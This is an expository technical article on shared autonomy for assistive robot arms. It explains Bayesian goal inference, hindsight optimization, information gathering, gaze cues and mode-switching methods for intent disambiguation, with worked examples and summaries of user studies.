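# Finding out what a user wants and showing what the robot has understood: intent disambiguation and legible motion in shared autonomy

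## Shared autonomy and the user's hidden goal

Shared autonomy combines a person's commands with the robot's own to control the robot. Much of the research concerns people with motor impairments who operate a robot arm, often mounted on a wheelchair, to fetch a cup, open a cabinet or pour cereal. The person steers, and the robot adds motion meant to make steering easier. Which motion is useful depends on the person's goal, meaning the object, place or outcome they are trying to reach, and the robot cannot observe it. The robot could ask by voice or on a screen, but Jain and Argall (2018) argue in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* that requiring people to state their goal can add to their mental load. Like most of the field, Jain and Argall infer the goal from the steering instead.

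Two lines of research start from this difficulty. In intent disambiguation, the robot acts so that the person's next commands help it distinguish between the possible goals. In legible assistance, the robot helps in a way that shows the person which goal it has inferred. Both use the same basic mathematics, most of which can be written in a few lines of probability.

### Steering an arm through a narrow device

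To place a gripper anywhere at any angle, a person has to control six variables, three for position and three for orientation. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Point and Go* that people who might use a wheelchair-mounted arm are often familiar with devices that have only two or three axes. Engineers work around this limit with control modes, each of which is a subset of the robot's movements that the device can command at one time. The user presses a button or switch to change modes.

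The number of modes depends on the device. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) had people operate a six-axis arm with two devices. A two-axis joystick needed five modes, and a head array, a headrest with three switches, needed seven. The switch behind the head stepped through the modes, and the left and right switches moved the gripper in opposite directions along a single dimension.

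The sip-and-puff tube conveys even less information, but for people with severe impairments it is often the only option. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) tested a version with four signals (hard sip, soft sip, hard puff, soft puff), which have to cover both directions of motion and both directions of mode switching. Unintended commands are common because breath is hard to regulate and controls both motion and mode switching, and fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw add to the problem. Some users have just two signals, inhale and exhale, and *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes stepping through modes with them as slow, demanding and sometimes impossible.

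Mode switching slows users down even with a good joystick. *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) reports that daily users of the JACO, a commercial assistive arm, named it as a key problem in interviews, and that it took up about 17.4% of execution time for able-bodied users. Wang and colleagues had 11 non-disabled people do kitchen tasks with standard mode switching. An average trial lasted 112 seconds and contained 11 mode switches and 53 pauses in the joystick input. A robot that infers the user's goal only from commands gets no new information during these pauses.

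### The cup and the tissue box

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a cup and a tissue box that stand on a table in nearly the same direction from the gripper. The user wants a tissue. Suppose, for example, that the cup lies 10 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the tissue box 10 degrees to the right, and that the joystick is in a mode that slides the gripper forward, back, left and right.

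The goal set is the list of goals the robot will consider, here the cup and the tissue box. Designers have usually written this list in advance. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats that approach as a special case of a more general filter. In the special case, the list is fixed at the start and only the probabilities change afterwards. Other current systems build the list from camera images. *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) segments the image into objects, discards points close to the tabletop, drops candidates the gripper could not grasp, then raises or lowers the probability of each remaining candidate as the arm moves. Over 20 manipulation steps, the user's target was always among the correct candidates, and a confident prediction took 3.7 seconds on average. The test used recorded data from one operator, with no assistance acting on the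 arm.

The belief is the set of probabilities that the robot assigns to the goals on the list. To revise it after a joystick push, the robot needs a user model, which is an assumption about how likely each input is for each goal in each situation. The usual choice, known as the Boltzmann-rational model, makes better inputs exponentially more likely:

P(u | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, u, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, u′, g))

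Here u is the input, s is the current situation (mainly where the arm is), g is a goal, and the sum runs over every input u′ the user could have given. Q scores how good the input is for someone pursuing g, and β sets how closely users follow that score. At β = 0, every input is equally likely whatever the goal, so inputs carry no information about it. As β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring input. Definitions of Q vary: Liu and colleagues score an input by how much it reduces the distance to the goal, minus a penalty for effort, while Jain and Argall compare the direction of the user's command with that of the command the robot would issue for that goal.

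Bayes' rule then gives the new belief b:

new b(g) ∝ P(u | s, g) × old b(g)

The sign ∝ means the robot rescales the results so they add up to one. In the table scene, β = 3 and Q is the fraction of a push that goes toward the goal, which is the cosine of the angle between the push and the goal's direction.

| Push | Q for cup | Q for tissue box | Probability if the goal is the cup | Probability if the goal is the tissue box |
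|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.98 | 0.98 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Left | 0.17 | −0.17 | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Right | −0.17 | 0.17 | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Back | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The robot starts at 50% for each object, and the user pushes right. For the cup the product is 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.014, and for the tissue box it is 0.5 × 0.078 = 0.039. Dividing each by their sum gives 26% for the cup and 74% for the tissue box.

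A push forward would have left the belief at 50% each, since both goals make it equally likely, and a user pursuing either object will push forward about nine times out of ten. The push to the right is an informative input, one much more likely under one goal than under the others, but it is rare under this model. If the two objects stand at the same height, no input in a mode that only raises and lowers the gripper would show which of them the user wants.

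*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports results for a model of this family, calibrated on 1,968 cursor movements and tested on 194 more. The model picked the right goal 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along the path, 91.2% at halfway and 98.7% at three quarters. It was therefore least accurate early on, when help would save the most effort, and a cursor is an easier case than an arm that a person drives one mode at a time. People also find the problem hard. Jain and Argall replayed recorded arm movements to 12 observers and asked them to name the target. Their best algorithm was correct more often than the observers, partly because people tended to say "not sure" when a guess might have been wrong.

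### Goals that change midway

Halfway to the tissues, the user may decide on a drink instead. Jain and Argall allow for this with a transition term, p(new goal | old goal), which is the probability that a user who had one goal a moment ago now has another. The update becomes

new b(g) ∝ P(u | s, g) × Σ p(g | g′) × old b(g′)

with the sum running over the old goals g′. They set the chance of a change at 0.1 per step and divided it evenly among the other goals.

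Leaving out the term for a change of goal makes the belief slow to recover when the user changes their mind. Each push to the right multiplies the odds in favour of the tissue box by about 2.8. If the angles are held fixed to simplify the arithmetic, ten pushes to the right raise the odds to roughly 33,000 to 1, and a user who now wants the cup needs ten pushes to the left just to bring the belief back to even. With a 0.1 chance of change, the belief in the tissue box levels off at 94%, and the cup overtakes it after two pushes to the left.

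Aronson and Short (2024) derive the general result in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*. Without a transition term, the log-probabilities add up with each input, so a constant command drives confidence up without limit. The effort needed to switch goals is then proportional to the effort already spent on the old one. They propose multiplying the old log-probabilities by a number below one at each step, so that old evidence fades. They were analysing the system that Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) present in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, which assumes that users do not change their goal or their actions in response to the robot's help.

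Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, found a more severe version of the problem in simulation. In their system, the joystick selects among goals while the robot's belief is evenly split between them, and adjusts the manner of approach once the belief strongly favors one. Simulated users who headed for the wrong coffee cup for long enough could no longer switch to the other, because no joystick input would move the robot toward it. Training the system to preserve inputs that could still change the belief solved this.

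Evidence from real users supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Jain and Argall asked 12 able-bodied novices to switch goals partway through some trials. An older method without a transition term often gave high probability to the wrong goal after the switch, and their method did significantly better on a measure that penalizes confident errors. But the two methods also use different evidence (path length in one, joystick direction and proximity in the other), so the improvement can't be attributed to the transition term alone.

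The term also limits how confident the robot can become, and it makes the belief fade whenever the user stops giving input. Gopinath and Argall point out that during a pause the belief settles at the long-run distribution implied by the transition probabilities. With Jain and Argall's even split, this is harmless because every goal ends up equally likely. If the probabilities are uneven, the robot comes out of each pause biased toward certain goals, even though the user did nothing to cause the bias, and users of these arms pause constantly.

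### Mixing the two commands

Once it has a belief, the robot can compute its own command toward the likeliest goal and blend it with the user's:

command to the arm = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The weight α is the robot's share of control, though some papers, such as Liu and colleagues', use their symbol for the user's share. The robot's share usually rises with its confidence about the user's goal, on the reasoning that help toward the wrong goal can be worse than no help. Blending is common, but Javdani and colleagues instead use hindsight optimization, which chooses the action with the lowest expected cost as if the goal would become known after the next step.

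Designers choose how to measure the robot's confidence, and the choice makes a large difference to how much control the robot takes. Jain and Argall use the gap in probability between the two most likely goals. The robot's share of control stays at zero until the gap exceeds 30 percentage points and reaches its maximum of 70% once the gap passes 90. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) also sets the share by that gap. Gopinath and Argall use only the probability of the leading goal, with thresholds that fall as the number of goals rises. With two goals, the robot's share starts to rise at a probability of 60% and reaches its maximum, also 70%, at a probability of 70%.

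After one push to the right in the table scene, the belief is 74% for the tissue box. Gopinath and Argall's rule already gives the robot its full share of control. Under Jain and Argall's rule, the gap is 48 points and the robot's share is still below the maximum. With five objects on the table, as in one of Gopinath and Argall's tasks, the thresholds in Gopinath and Argall's rule fall to 24% and 28%, so the robot can hold most of the control while its leading guess is more likely wrong than right.

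### What the robot and the user cannot observe

Suppose the user has pushed right once and now holds the joystick forward, and the robot has a 70% share of control. The robot's command aims at the tissue box, so the blended motion runs about 7 degrees right of straight ahead. If the robot's belief had settled on the cup, the motion would run 7 degrees to the left. After 10 centimetres of travel, the gripper is little more than a centimetre off the centre line in either case. Someone watching from a wheelchair would have trouble telling which object the arm is heading for.

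The robot does not know the user's goal, and the user does not know what the robot believes that goal to be. According to Liu and colleagues, users keep steering even when the robot has inferred the right goal, because they cannot tell from its motion that they could let go. When the inference is wrong, they find out only after the arm has gone well off course, and correcting it then takes a lot of input. Liu and colleagues propose making the assistance legible, so that an observer can infer the correct goal from the motion quickly and confidently.

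A screen or a voice can also reveal the inferred goal. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested both with 25 people recruited on a university campus, who sorted and shelved objects with a robot arm. In some conditions the system drew a box around the object it had inferred or spoke its name, and in others it also gave its probabilities for the alternatives. With all four kinds of feedback, the inferred goal matched the task's goal for a larger share of the time and changed less often. Adding the probabilities brought no significant further gain. Participants knew which condition they were in, which may have affected their trust ratings more than these logged measures. The inference and blending software was the same in every condition, so the improvement had to come from the joystick input. People who knew the robot's current guess steered differently,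 which gave the robot better evidence about the goal.

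## When it pays to find out the goal before helping

A robot that estimates a 74% chance that the user wants the tissue box and a 26% chance that they want the cup can leave most of the steering to the user for now, or look for a motion that would help with either object. It can also act mainly to find out which object the user wants. This takes time and can get in the user's way, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how well the robot can help without it.

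### Leaving more control to the user

Jain and Argall's blending rule and Gopinath and Argall's both hold the robot back until its confidence passes a threshold. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, replace the threshold with the entropy of the belief, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the goals:

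H = −Σ b(g) × log b(g)

Entropy is zero when one goal has all the probability and largest when every goal is equally likely. Genua and colleagues divide H by its largest possible value, log n for n goals, which gives a number Ĥ between 0 and 1. Their controller then plans the gripper's path ten steps ahead, keeping this sum as low as it can:

Ĥ × (distance to the position the user has commanded)² + (1 − Ĥ) × Σ b(g) × (distance to g)²

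The robot's share of control is in effect 1 − Ĥ. With two goals and a 74% belief in one of them, Ĥ is 0.83, so the robot's share is 17%. Gopinath and Argall's rule would give it 70% at the same belief. Under 1 − Ĥ, the robot's share reaches 67% at a belief of 94%, and 92% at a belief of 99%.

Twenty participants used a gamepad to pick three items, in a set order, out of a tote with six possible targets. Each tried the entropy-based controller and two others. One of these needs the target specified in advance. It leaves the arm entirely to the user until the arm is close to that target, then finishes the approach by itself. The other pulls the arm toward all the targets at once, weighting them by distance.

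| Controller | Time per item | Gripper path | Joystick input | "I felt I was in control" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based | 4.4 s | 0.47 m | 19.7 | 5.65 |
| Manual until close | 11.2 s | 0.84 m | 49.8 | 5.80 |
| Distance-weighted | 24.7 s | 2.37 m | 108.1 | 3.10 |

The differences in time, path and input are large, but it's hard to say how much of them comes from the entropy rule, because the entropy-based controller was also the only one that used an eye tracker. Genua and colleagues leave a comparison with motion data alone to future work. The entropy-based controller reached 90% confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds on average. Participants' ratings of it and the manual-until-close controller did not differ significantly on any question, including those about workload, even though the manual-until-close controller took more than twice as long.

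The formula can also give the robot most of the control before it knows which item the user wants. Suppose the robot has ruled out four of the six items and the other two stand at 50% each. This lowers Ĥ to 0.39, so the robot's share of control is 61%. But the second term is smallest at the average of the remaining goals, so the robot pulls the gripper toward a point halfway between the two items, where there may be nothing to pick up. That direction is sensible when the gripper is across the table, but not when it is a few centimetres from the items.

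### Helping with several goals at once

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* presents such in-between motion as an advantage. Javdani and colleagues argue that systems that wait for a confident prediction often withhold help that would have been useful whatever the user's goal was.

In the table scene, the directions to the cup and the tissue box are 20 degrees apart. While the gripper is far from both, a step straight toward the tissue box makes 94% as much progress toward the cup as a step straight toward the cup. A step straight ahead, midway between the two, makes 98% of the possible progress toward each. If the robot believes the two objects are equally likely to be the goal, straight ahead is the best direction. If it gives the tissue box a 74% probability, the best direction is about 5 degrees to the right of straight ahead. In both cases, the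 expected progress toward the object the user wants is within about 2% of what the robot could achieve if it knew the goal. Under Jain and Argall's rule, a robot that believed the objects were equally likely would give no help.

Javdani and colleagues treat the general problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a planning problem in which some of the facts that matter are hidden. Here the hidden fact is the user's goal. An exact solution would need a cost for every belief the robot might come to hold, which is usually too much to compute. Hindsight optimization replaces it with something much cheaper:

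1. For each goal g, the robot works out C(s, a, g), the total cost of taking action a in situation s and then doing everything right for that goal. In Javdani and colleagues' system, every step costs the same until the gripper gets near the goal, so from a distance this is roughly the number of steps left.
2. It averages these costs over its belief: Σ b(g) × C(s, a, g).
3. It takes the action with the lowest average and adds it to the user's command.
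4. It updates the belief from the user's next input and starts again.

The approximation is in step 1, where each C(s, a, g) assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next step onward, as it would need to in order to do everything right.

In the first of three user studies by Javdani and colleagues, 10 people grasped objects with a joystick-controlled arm, an experiment first reported by Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). In the second, 23 people used the arm to pick up bites of food. In both studies, participants reached their goals faster and with less joystick input using hindsight optimization than using an earlier method that predicts one goal and blends in help toward it. In the grasping study, participants felt more in control with the earlier method but had no clear overall preference. In the feeding study, which was the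 harder task, they preferred hindsight optimization. People may mind losing some control less when the task is difficult, but two studies with different tasks and participants can't establish this.

In the third study, 28 people wrapped gifts alongside a robot working on the same objects, so the robot had to avoid whichever object the person wanted next. Participants spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot than when it predicted one goal and then acted. Results for total completion time were mixed, because a robot that has settled on one goal can use a better optimized motion planner.

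### Why hindsight optimization never pays for information

The value of information is how much learning something would lower the expected cost of the decision that follows. Hindsight optimization always sets this value to zero.

Suppose the gripper is between the cup and the tissue box, so any step toward one is a step away from the other, and the user has let go of the joystick. Going for the right object adds no penalty. Going for the wrong one adds a penalty of 4, because the user has to notice the mistake and bring the arm back. The robot can also take an information-gathering action, which has a penalty of 1 and reveals the goal with certainty. Waiting a moment has a penalty of 0.5 and reveals nothing, because there is no joystick input.

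Let p be the probability of the more likely object. Committing to that object has an expected loss of 4 × (1 − p). This is also the value of information, since a robot that knew the goal would have no loss. Gathering information has a total loss of 1, so it is better than committing when 4 × (1 − p) is more than 1, that is, when p is below 0.75.

Under hindsight optimization, committing still scores 4 × (1 − p) and gathering still scores 1, but waiting scores only 0.5 because the method assumes the robot will know what to do afterward. Waiting therefore looks better than gathering at every value of p, and better than committing whenever p is below 0.875.

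| Probability of the likelier object | Cost of committing | Cost of gathering | Score for waiting | Best choice | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Gather | Wait |
| 74% | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Gather | Wait |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Commit | Wait |
| 90% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Commit | Commit |

Waiting doesn't change the robot's belief, so it repeats the calculation and waits again. After three waits, the total penalty is 1.5, more than the penalty for finding out the goal, and the robot still doesn't know which object the user wants. At 80%, it should have gone straight for the tissue box.

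Before an input arrives, the robot's possible next beliefs always average out to its current one. If it is 74% sure of one object and the next input will reveal the goal, its belief has a 74% chance of moving to 100% and a 26% chance of moving to 0%, which still averages 74%. The score in step 2 is a weighted sum of probabilities, so its expected value depends only on that average and is the same however much the next input will reveal. The actual expected loss from having to decide does depend on how much the input reveals, because it is 4 times the probability of the less likely object, which is 1.04 now and zero at either extreme.

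Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation for two reasons. First, the method works well when information is easy to get, as it usually is while a user is steering. If the user in the example had kept a hand on the joystick and pushed left or right during the wait, waiting would have revealed the goal for 0.5, and the scores in the table would have been correct. Second, they see it as an advantage that the method will not oppose the user to gather information. A planner rewarded for gathering information might start toward the cup when the tissues are the more likely goal, because an angry correction would be very informative. For someone who steers by sip-and-puff, that correction could take several mode switches.

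That second reason is good while the user is giving commands. It is much weaker when the user stops, as users of these arms often do, because there is then no command to oppose.

Later work adds alternatives to hindsight optimization. *From Novice to Skilled* (Backman et al., 2023) describes a planner by Yow and colleagues for grasping in clutter, where many goals fit the same input. At each step, the planner can take the hindsight-optimization action, help toward a single goal, or give no help. Giving no help could let the user's steering show which goal they want, without the robot opposing it.

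### When the goals don't need separating

Hindsight optimization is also defensible because a robot often doesn't need the information it lacks. *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) gives the example of a route that runs to the right and then splits toward two goals, one up and one down. At first the user pushes right, and the robot can't infer the goal from that, but it should move right whichever goal the user has. At the split, the robot does need to know the goal, and it can infer it from whether the user next pushes up or down.

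Aronson and Admoni turn this into a proposition about regret, which is how much worse the robot's action is than the best action for the user's actual goal. They assume two goals, a finite set of n actions, and a user who follows the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. R_min is the regret of the robot's mildest possible mistake, and R_max is the regret of its worst.

The proof has two steps. First, once mistakes are costly enough, a robot that observes the user's best action will respond with the best action itself. Regret can then arise only when the user does something else. Second, the user model makes such slips exponentially rarer as mistakes become more costly, which gives

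expected regret ≤ R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (n − 1))

Suppose there are five actions and the worst mistake is twice as bad as the mildest. Once the condition in the first step holds, the bound on expected regret is 0.26 for R_min = 5 and 0.004 for R_min = 10. Expected regret goes to zero as R_min grows, even though each mistake gets worse.

The guarantee depends largely on the Boltzmann model, in which people become more accurate as the stakes rise. Real users may not, because a tremor doesn't stop when the glass is full and a sip-and-puff device can misread a breath at any time. Aronson and Admoni say that the guarantee fails for users who act randomly or by mistake.

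They are more interested in a failure that happens with a perfect user. Partway along the route that splits, the best motion is already diagonal, up and to the right for one goal and down and to the right for the other. If the user can steer along only one axis at a time, the best they can do for either goal is to push right. The robot then learns nothing about which goal they want, at a moment when it could already be moving up or down. The control modes cause this failure, which can make the robot's help arbitrarily poor.

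In the table scene, not knowing the goal matters little while the gripper is far away. It would matter more if the two objects needed different grips, because a robot that knew the goal could turn the gripper while the user drove it forward. One remedy is to choose a control mode in which the user must next push the joystick differently for each goal. Another is to use evidence other than the joystick input.

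### Gaze as an early cue

People tend to look at an object before they reach for it, so Aronson and Admoni added an eye tracker. They designed a task in which the user's first commands usually don't reveal the goal. The gripper started midway between two cups whose handles pointed in different directions. People doing this kind of task usually begin by driving the gripper forward and leveling it, which is the same for both cups. A robot that knew the goal could use that time to slide the gripper sideways and rotate it toward the correct handle.

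Twelve participants controlled the arm from home through a video link. The robot inferred the goal from the joystick, from gaze, or from both, and each person did four trials with each version. When the robot used both signals, gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21 of 47 trials, later in 9, and not at all in 17. Trials with an early prediction were significantly shorter than trials with the joystick alone, and users spent a smaller fraction of them pushing the stick. The study didn't control when participants looked at the cup, so the trials with an early glance may have been shorter partly for some other reason. But the robot's motion fits well with the explanation that early predictions saved time. Sideways help began sooner after an early glance, while forward help, which didn't depend on the goal, was about the same in every condition.

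Averaged over all the trials, adding gaze to the joystick brought no significant improvement, and gaze alone was significantly slower than either alternative. In about a third of the trials that used gaze, the person never looked at either cup in a way the system could use. Wrong predictions were worse than missing ones. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved toward it. The person then watched the arm and that cup to avoid a collision, and the system counted these looks as further evidence for the wrong goal. When gaze was the only evidence, people couldn't correct the prediction even by pushing the joystick fully toward the other cup. One participant compared it to holding on to "a slimy eel", and some gave up and changed their goal to match the robot's.

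Genua and colleagues' participants worked from a screen and had to pick particular items out of a crowded tote, so they probably looked at the targets more reliably than people choosing between two familiar cups. The robot also combined gaze with the direction of the joystick command. The eye tracker may therefore explain much of the speed advantage in this study but help much less in other settings.

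### Acting to learn the goal

Gaze takes no extra effort from the user, but the robot has to rely on whatever glances the user happens to make. The robot can also act to elicit more informative input. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, did this by bringing in active learning, in which a system chooses which data to collect. Their planner balances moving to an information-rich state, where the user's next input would reveal a lot about the goal, against moving toward the goal it currently estimates to be most likely.

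They tested it with people who were doing something else at the same time, which seems a good place to look for a benefit. A multitasking user gives few commands, so the robot may not get a steady supply of evidence about the goal without seeking it, and whatever it learns early is more useful. *Shared Autonomy for Teleoperation*, a University of Colorado project description, gives the purpose as letting the robot work on its own once it has determined the goal.

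Brooks and Szafir compared the balanced system with plain teleoperation and with an ordinary shared-autonomy system that only moves toward the inferred goal. Both kinds of shared autonomy did significantly better than teleoperation. The belief settled on the user's goal sooner, and people finished faster. Information gathering can't explain this advantage, because the ordinary system had it too. Brooks and Szafir report trade-offs between the two shared-autonomy systems, so the study doesn't settle whether gathering information is better than giving ordinary help.

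*Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022) uses a simpler rule for when to gather information about the user's goal. The user and the robot take turns. On its turn, the robot checks the entropy of its belief about the goal. If the entropy is above a threshold, the robot moves to a position and control mode in which the user's next input should be most informative. Otherwise, it moves toward the most likely goal.

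An entropy threshold is easy to compute, but it doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. In the example with the cup and the tissue box, gathering information is worthwhile when p is below 0.75, which corresponds to an entropy above 0.81 bits. If the penalty for a wrong choice were 20 instead of 4, for example because the cup is full of hot tea, gathering would be worthwhile at any p below 0.95, or an entropy above 0.29 bits. If the penalty were only 2, gathering would never be worthwhile, even at 50% each. No single threshold is right for all three cases. Genua and colleagues' controller also leaves out the penalty, so it would give the robot the same share of control whether or not the tea was hot.

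In the doctoral thesis *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, Javdani (2017) argues that a robot can often do something useful while it is still uncertain, and that when it gathers information, it should remove just enough uncertainty to make the decision at hand. If the user wants one of two identical mugs and doesn't care which, the robot doesn't need to find out anything, even if the entropy is high.

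*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry et al., 2016) describes an autonomous car that tests whether a nearby driver is attentive or distracted. The car plans to edge into the person's lane and observe the response, which differs between the two kinds of driver. Its planner adds a reward for the expected drop in uncertainty to the ordinary reward for driving well, so the car probes only when the expected information outweighs any loss in driving reward. In simulation and with people driving simulated cars, this probing estimated the driver's state significantly better than passive observation did.

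This is stronger evidence for information gathering than Brooks and Szafir's study, since the comparison is with a system that only observes. However, it measures how good the estimate is, and a better estimate matters only if it improves what the robot does next. Driving also differs from shared autonomy in who benefits. The driver whose lane the car edges into gets a small fright and may never benefit from what the car learns. In shared autonomy, the person who puts up with the detour gets better help afterward, but will stop using the arm if the detours become tiresome.

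The two kinds of planner also differ in what they assume about people. Hindsight optimization, as Javdani and colleagues use it, assumes that the robot's help doesn't affect the user's inputs. A car that probes has to assume that its actions do affect the driver, so it needs a model of how the driver will react. The journal version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, uses such a model to plan more efficient driving as well as to gather information.

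*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) combines the same two aims and reports better overall results in driving simulations than a baseline that learns passively. It uses a static model of the human driver and proposes relaxing this assumption in future work. A real driver may start to leave more room after an autonomous car has edged into the lane twice, and the car could mistake that wariness for the driver's usual style.

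## Choosing the control mode in which the user's input says most

In the table scene, a user pushes the joystick forward about nine times out of ten whichever object they want, so a forward push gives the robot no information about the goal. Without moving the arm, the robot can switch the device to a mode that only slides the gripper left and right. The user then has two inputs to choose from, and the better one depends on the goal. Under the same user model, with β = 3, someone who wants the tissue box pushes right 74% of the time, and someone who wants the cup pushes left 74% of the time. A single push raises the robot's belief in the object on that side from 50% to 74%. A sideways push in the original mode changed the belief by the same amount, but users rarely made one.

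Gopinath and Argall (2017), in *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*, named this idea inverse legibility because the robot infers the user's intent, whereas in legible motion a person infers the robot's. The robot picks a control mode in which the user's ordinary commands make that intent easy to infer.

In an earlier approach, Lee, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) trained people to give input that a fixed prediction algorithm could interpret (*Legible User Input for Intent Prediction*). Eight people steered a robot's hand toward one of two places with their own body movements. Half controlled a real robot, and half controlled a virtual one whose joints matched their own, which was much easier. During training, a display showed how confident the algorithm was in its guess, and the experimenters encouraged people to raise that number. Afterwards, with the display off,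 the algorithm's average confidence in the correct goal was significantly higher than before training. The gain was larger for the people with the easier controls, which suggests that training may help less for people who steer an arm by sip-and-puff. One participant memorized which inputs had worked in which situations and did badly in the final test. Choosing the control mode for users avoids most of this training, but may put them in a mode they don't want yet.

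### The fastest mode and the most informative mode

A robot can also switch modes to save time. Herlant and colleagues first had six able-bodied people use an arm with three modes to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. A switch took one to three seconds on average, depending on the modes involved. Participants made an average of more than 100 switches each over about half an hour and did not get significantly faster at switching.

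To find out when people choose to switch, Herlant and colleagues then used a much simpler task. Fifteen online participants moved a dot across a map with two arrow keys, which moved it horizontally in one mode and vertically in the other. In some trials, every switch was delayed by one or two seconds. One map had a diagonal tunnel that took many switches to get through, and some people began to take the longer way round it when switching was slow. This suggested that they were minimizing time rather than distance.

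The time-optimal method therefore assigns a time to each key press and each mode switch, then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, to compute the shortest time to the goal from every position in every mode. The best mode at each position is the one with the least time left. Participants were already in the best mode 93%, 73% and 91% of the time on the three maps.

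In the last study, 13 people tried the dot task with automatic switching. They preferred it to switching by hand and thought it happened at the right times and places (5.7 out of 7), but they were no faster. Herlant and colleagues think this is because the method switches when people would have switched anyway.

The method needs a known goal. In the table scene, suppose both objects are 50 cm away and the device moves the gripper along one dimension at a time. Reaching either object takes about 49 cm of forward motion and 9 cm of sideways motion. If the device starts in its forward mode, the fastest plan is to move all the way forward, switch modes once and finish sideways. This is the fastest plan for both objects, so not knowing the goal doesn't change the plan. But a robot that infers the goal from the user's commands gets no information about which object the user wants during the first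 49 of the 58 cm.

A robot that follows Gopinath and Argall's idea would switch to the sideways mode at once. The trip then takes two mode changes instead of one, but the robot gets evidence about the goal from the first push and can help with the rest. The extra change is worthwhile only if that help saves more effort than the change takes.

It also has a drawback that Herlant and colleagues' participants mostly didn't face. *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (2025) warns that automatic mode changes may not match what the user intends, which can cause frustration or errors. Even when Herlant and colleagues' time-optimal method switched modes when people would have done so themselves, many were surprised the first time, because nobody had told them which trials would have automatic switching. If the robot switches modes to help it infer what the user wants,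 the user will often see no reason for the switch.

### How the algorithm scores a mode

Gopinath and Argall published a full version of the method in 2020. The user presses a button to ask for the most informative mode, and the robot works out which one it is by simulating what would happen to its belief if the gripper moved in each direction:

1. It takes one dimension, such as left–right, and simulates a steady command in one direction, updating the belief as if the user had given that command.
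2. At a time shortly ahead, it takes three numbers from the projected belief: the highest probability (Γ), the sum of the differences between every pair of probabilities (Λ), and the gap between the two highest (Ω).
3. It continues the simulation to a later time and works out how much each goal's probability changes per unit of distance between the two times. The sum of the differences between every pair of these rates is the gradient spread (Υ).
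4. It combines the four numbers into a score, D = w × (Γ × Λ × Ω) + (1 − w) × Υ, with w set to 0.5.
5. It does the same for the opposite direction and adds the two scores to get the score for the dimension.
6. It adds up the scores of all the dimensions in each control mode and switches to the mode with the highest total.

The product Γ × Λ × Ω is the short-term part of the score. The gradient spread accounts for motions that change the belief little at first but would separate the goals if the user kept going. The short-term part has the following values for some example beliefs.

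| Projected belief | Highest (Γ) | Pairwise differences (Λ) | Top-two gap (Ω) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.74, 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.170 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.192 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

With two goals, Λ and Ω are the same number, so the product is the highest probability times the square of the gap. Doubling the gap therefore more than quadruples the score. In the table scene, the two goals start out equally likely. A simulated forward push leaves both at 0.5 and scores 0. If a simulated run to the right raises the tissue box's probability to 0.9 and a run to the left does the same for the cup, each run scores 0.576. The algorithm correctly picks the sideways mode.

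### What is heuristic about the score

Gopinath and Argall call the measures heuristic. They chose features that tend to be high when a belief is easy to act on, multiplied three of them, and set the weight w by trial. They report that the method worked less well with only some of the four features. This is a reason to keep all four, but it doesn't show that a product is the right way to combine them.

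In the last row of the table, the product is zero because two of the three goals are tied, even though the motion gives the robot useful information by nearly ruling out the third.

A more serious problem is that the short-term part measures how concentrated the belief will be rather than how much the user's input will reveal. Suppose the robot already gives the tissue box a 90% probability. With Bayesian updating, a simulated push forward or back doesn't change the belief, so the forward–back dimension scores 0.576 for each direction, or 1.152 in total. A simulated push to the right raises the belief to 96% and scores 0.823, while a push to the left lowers it to 76% and scores 0.206, for a total of 1.029. The short-term part therefore ranks the forward–back dimension higher, even though commands along it can't reveal anything.

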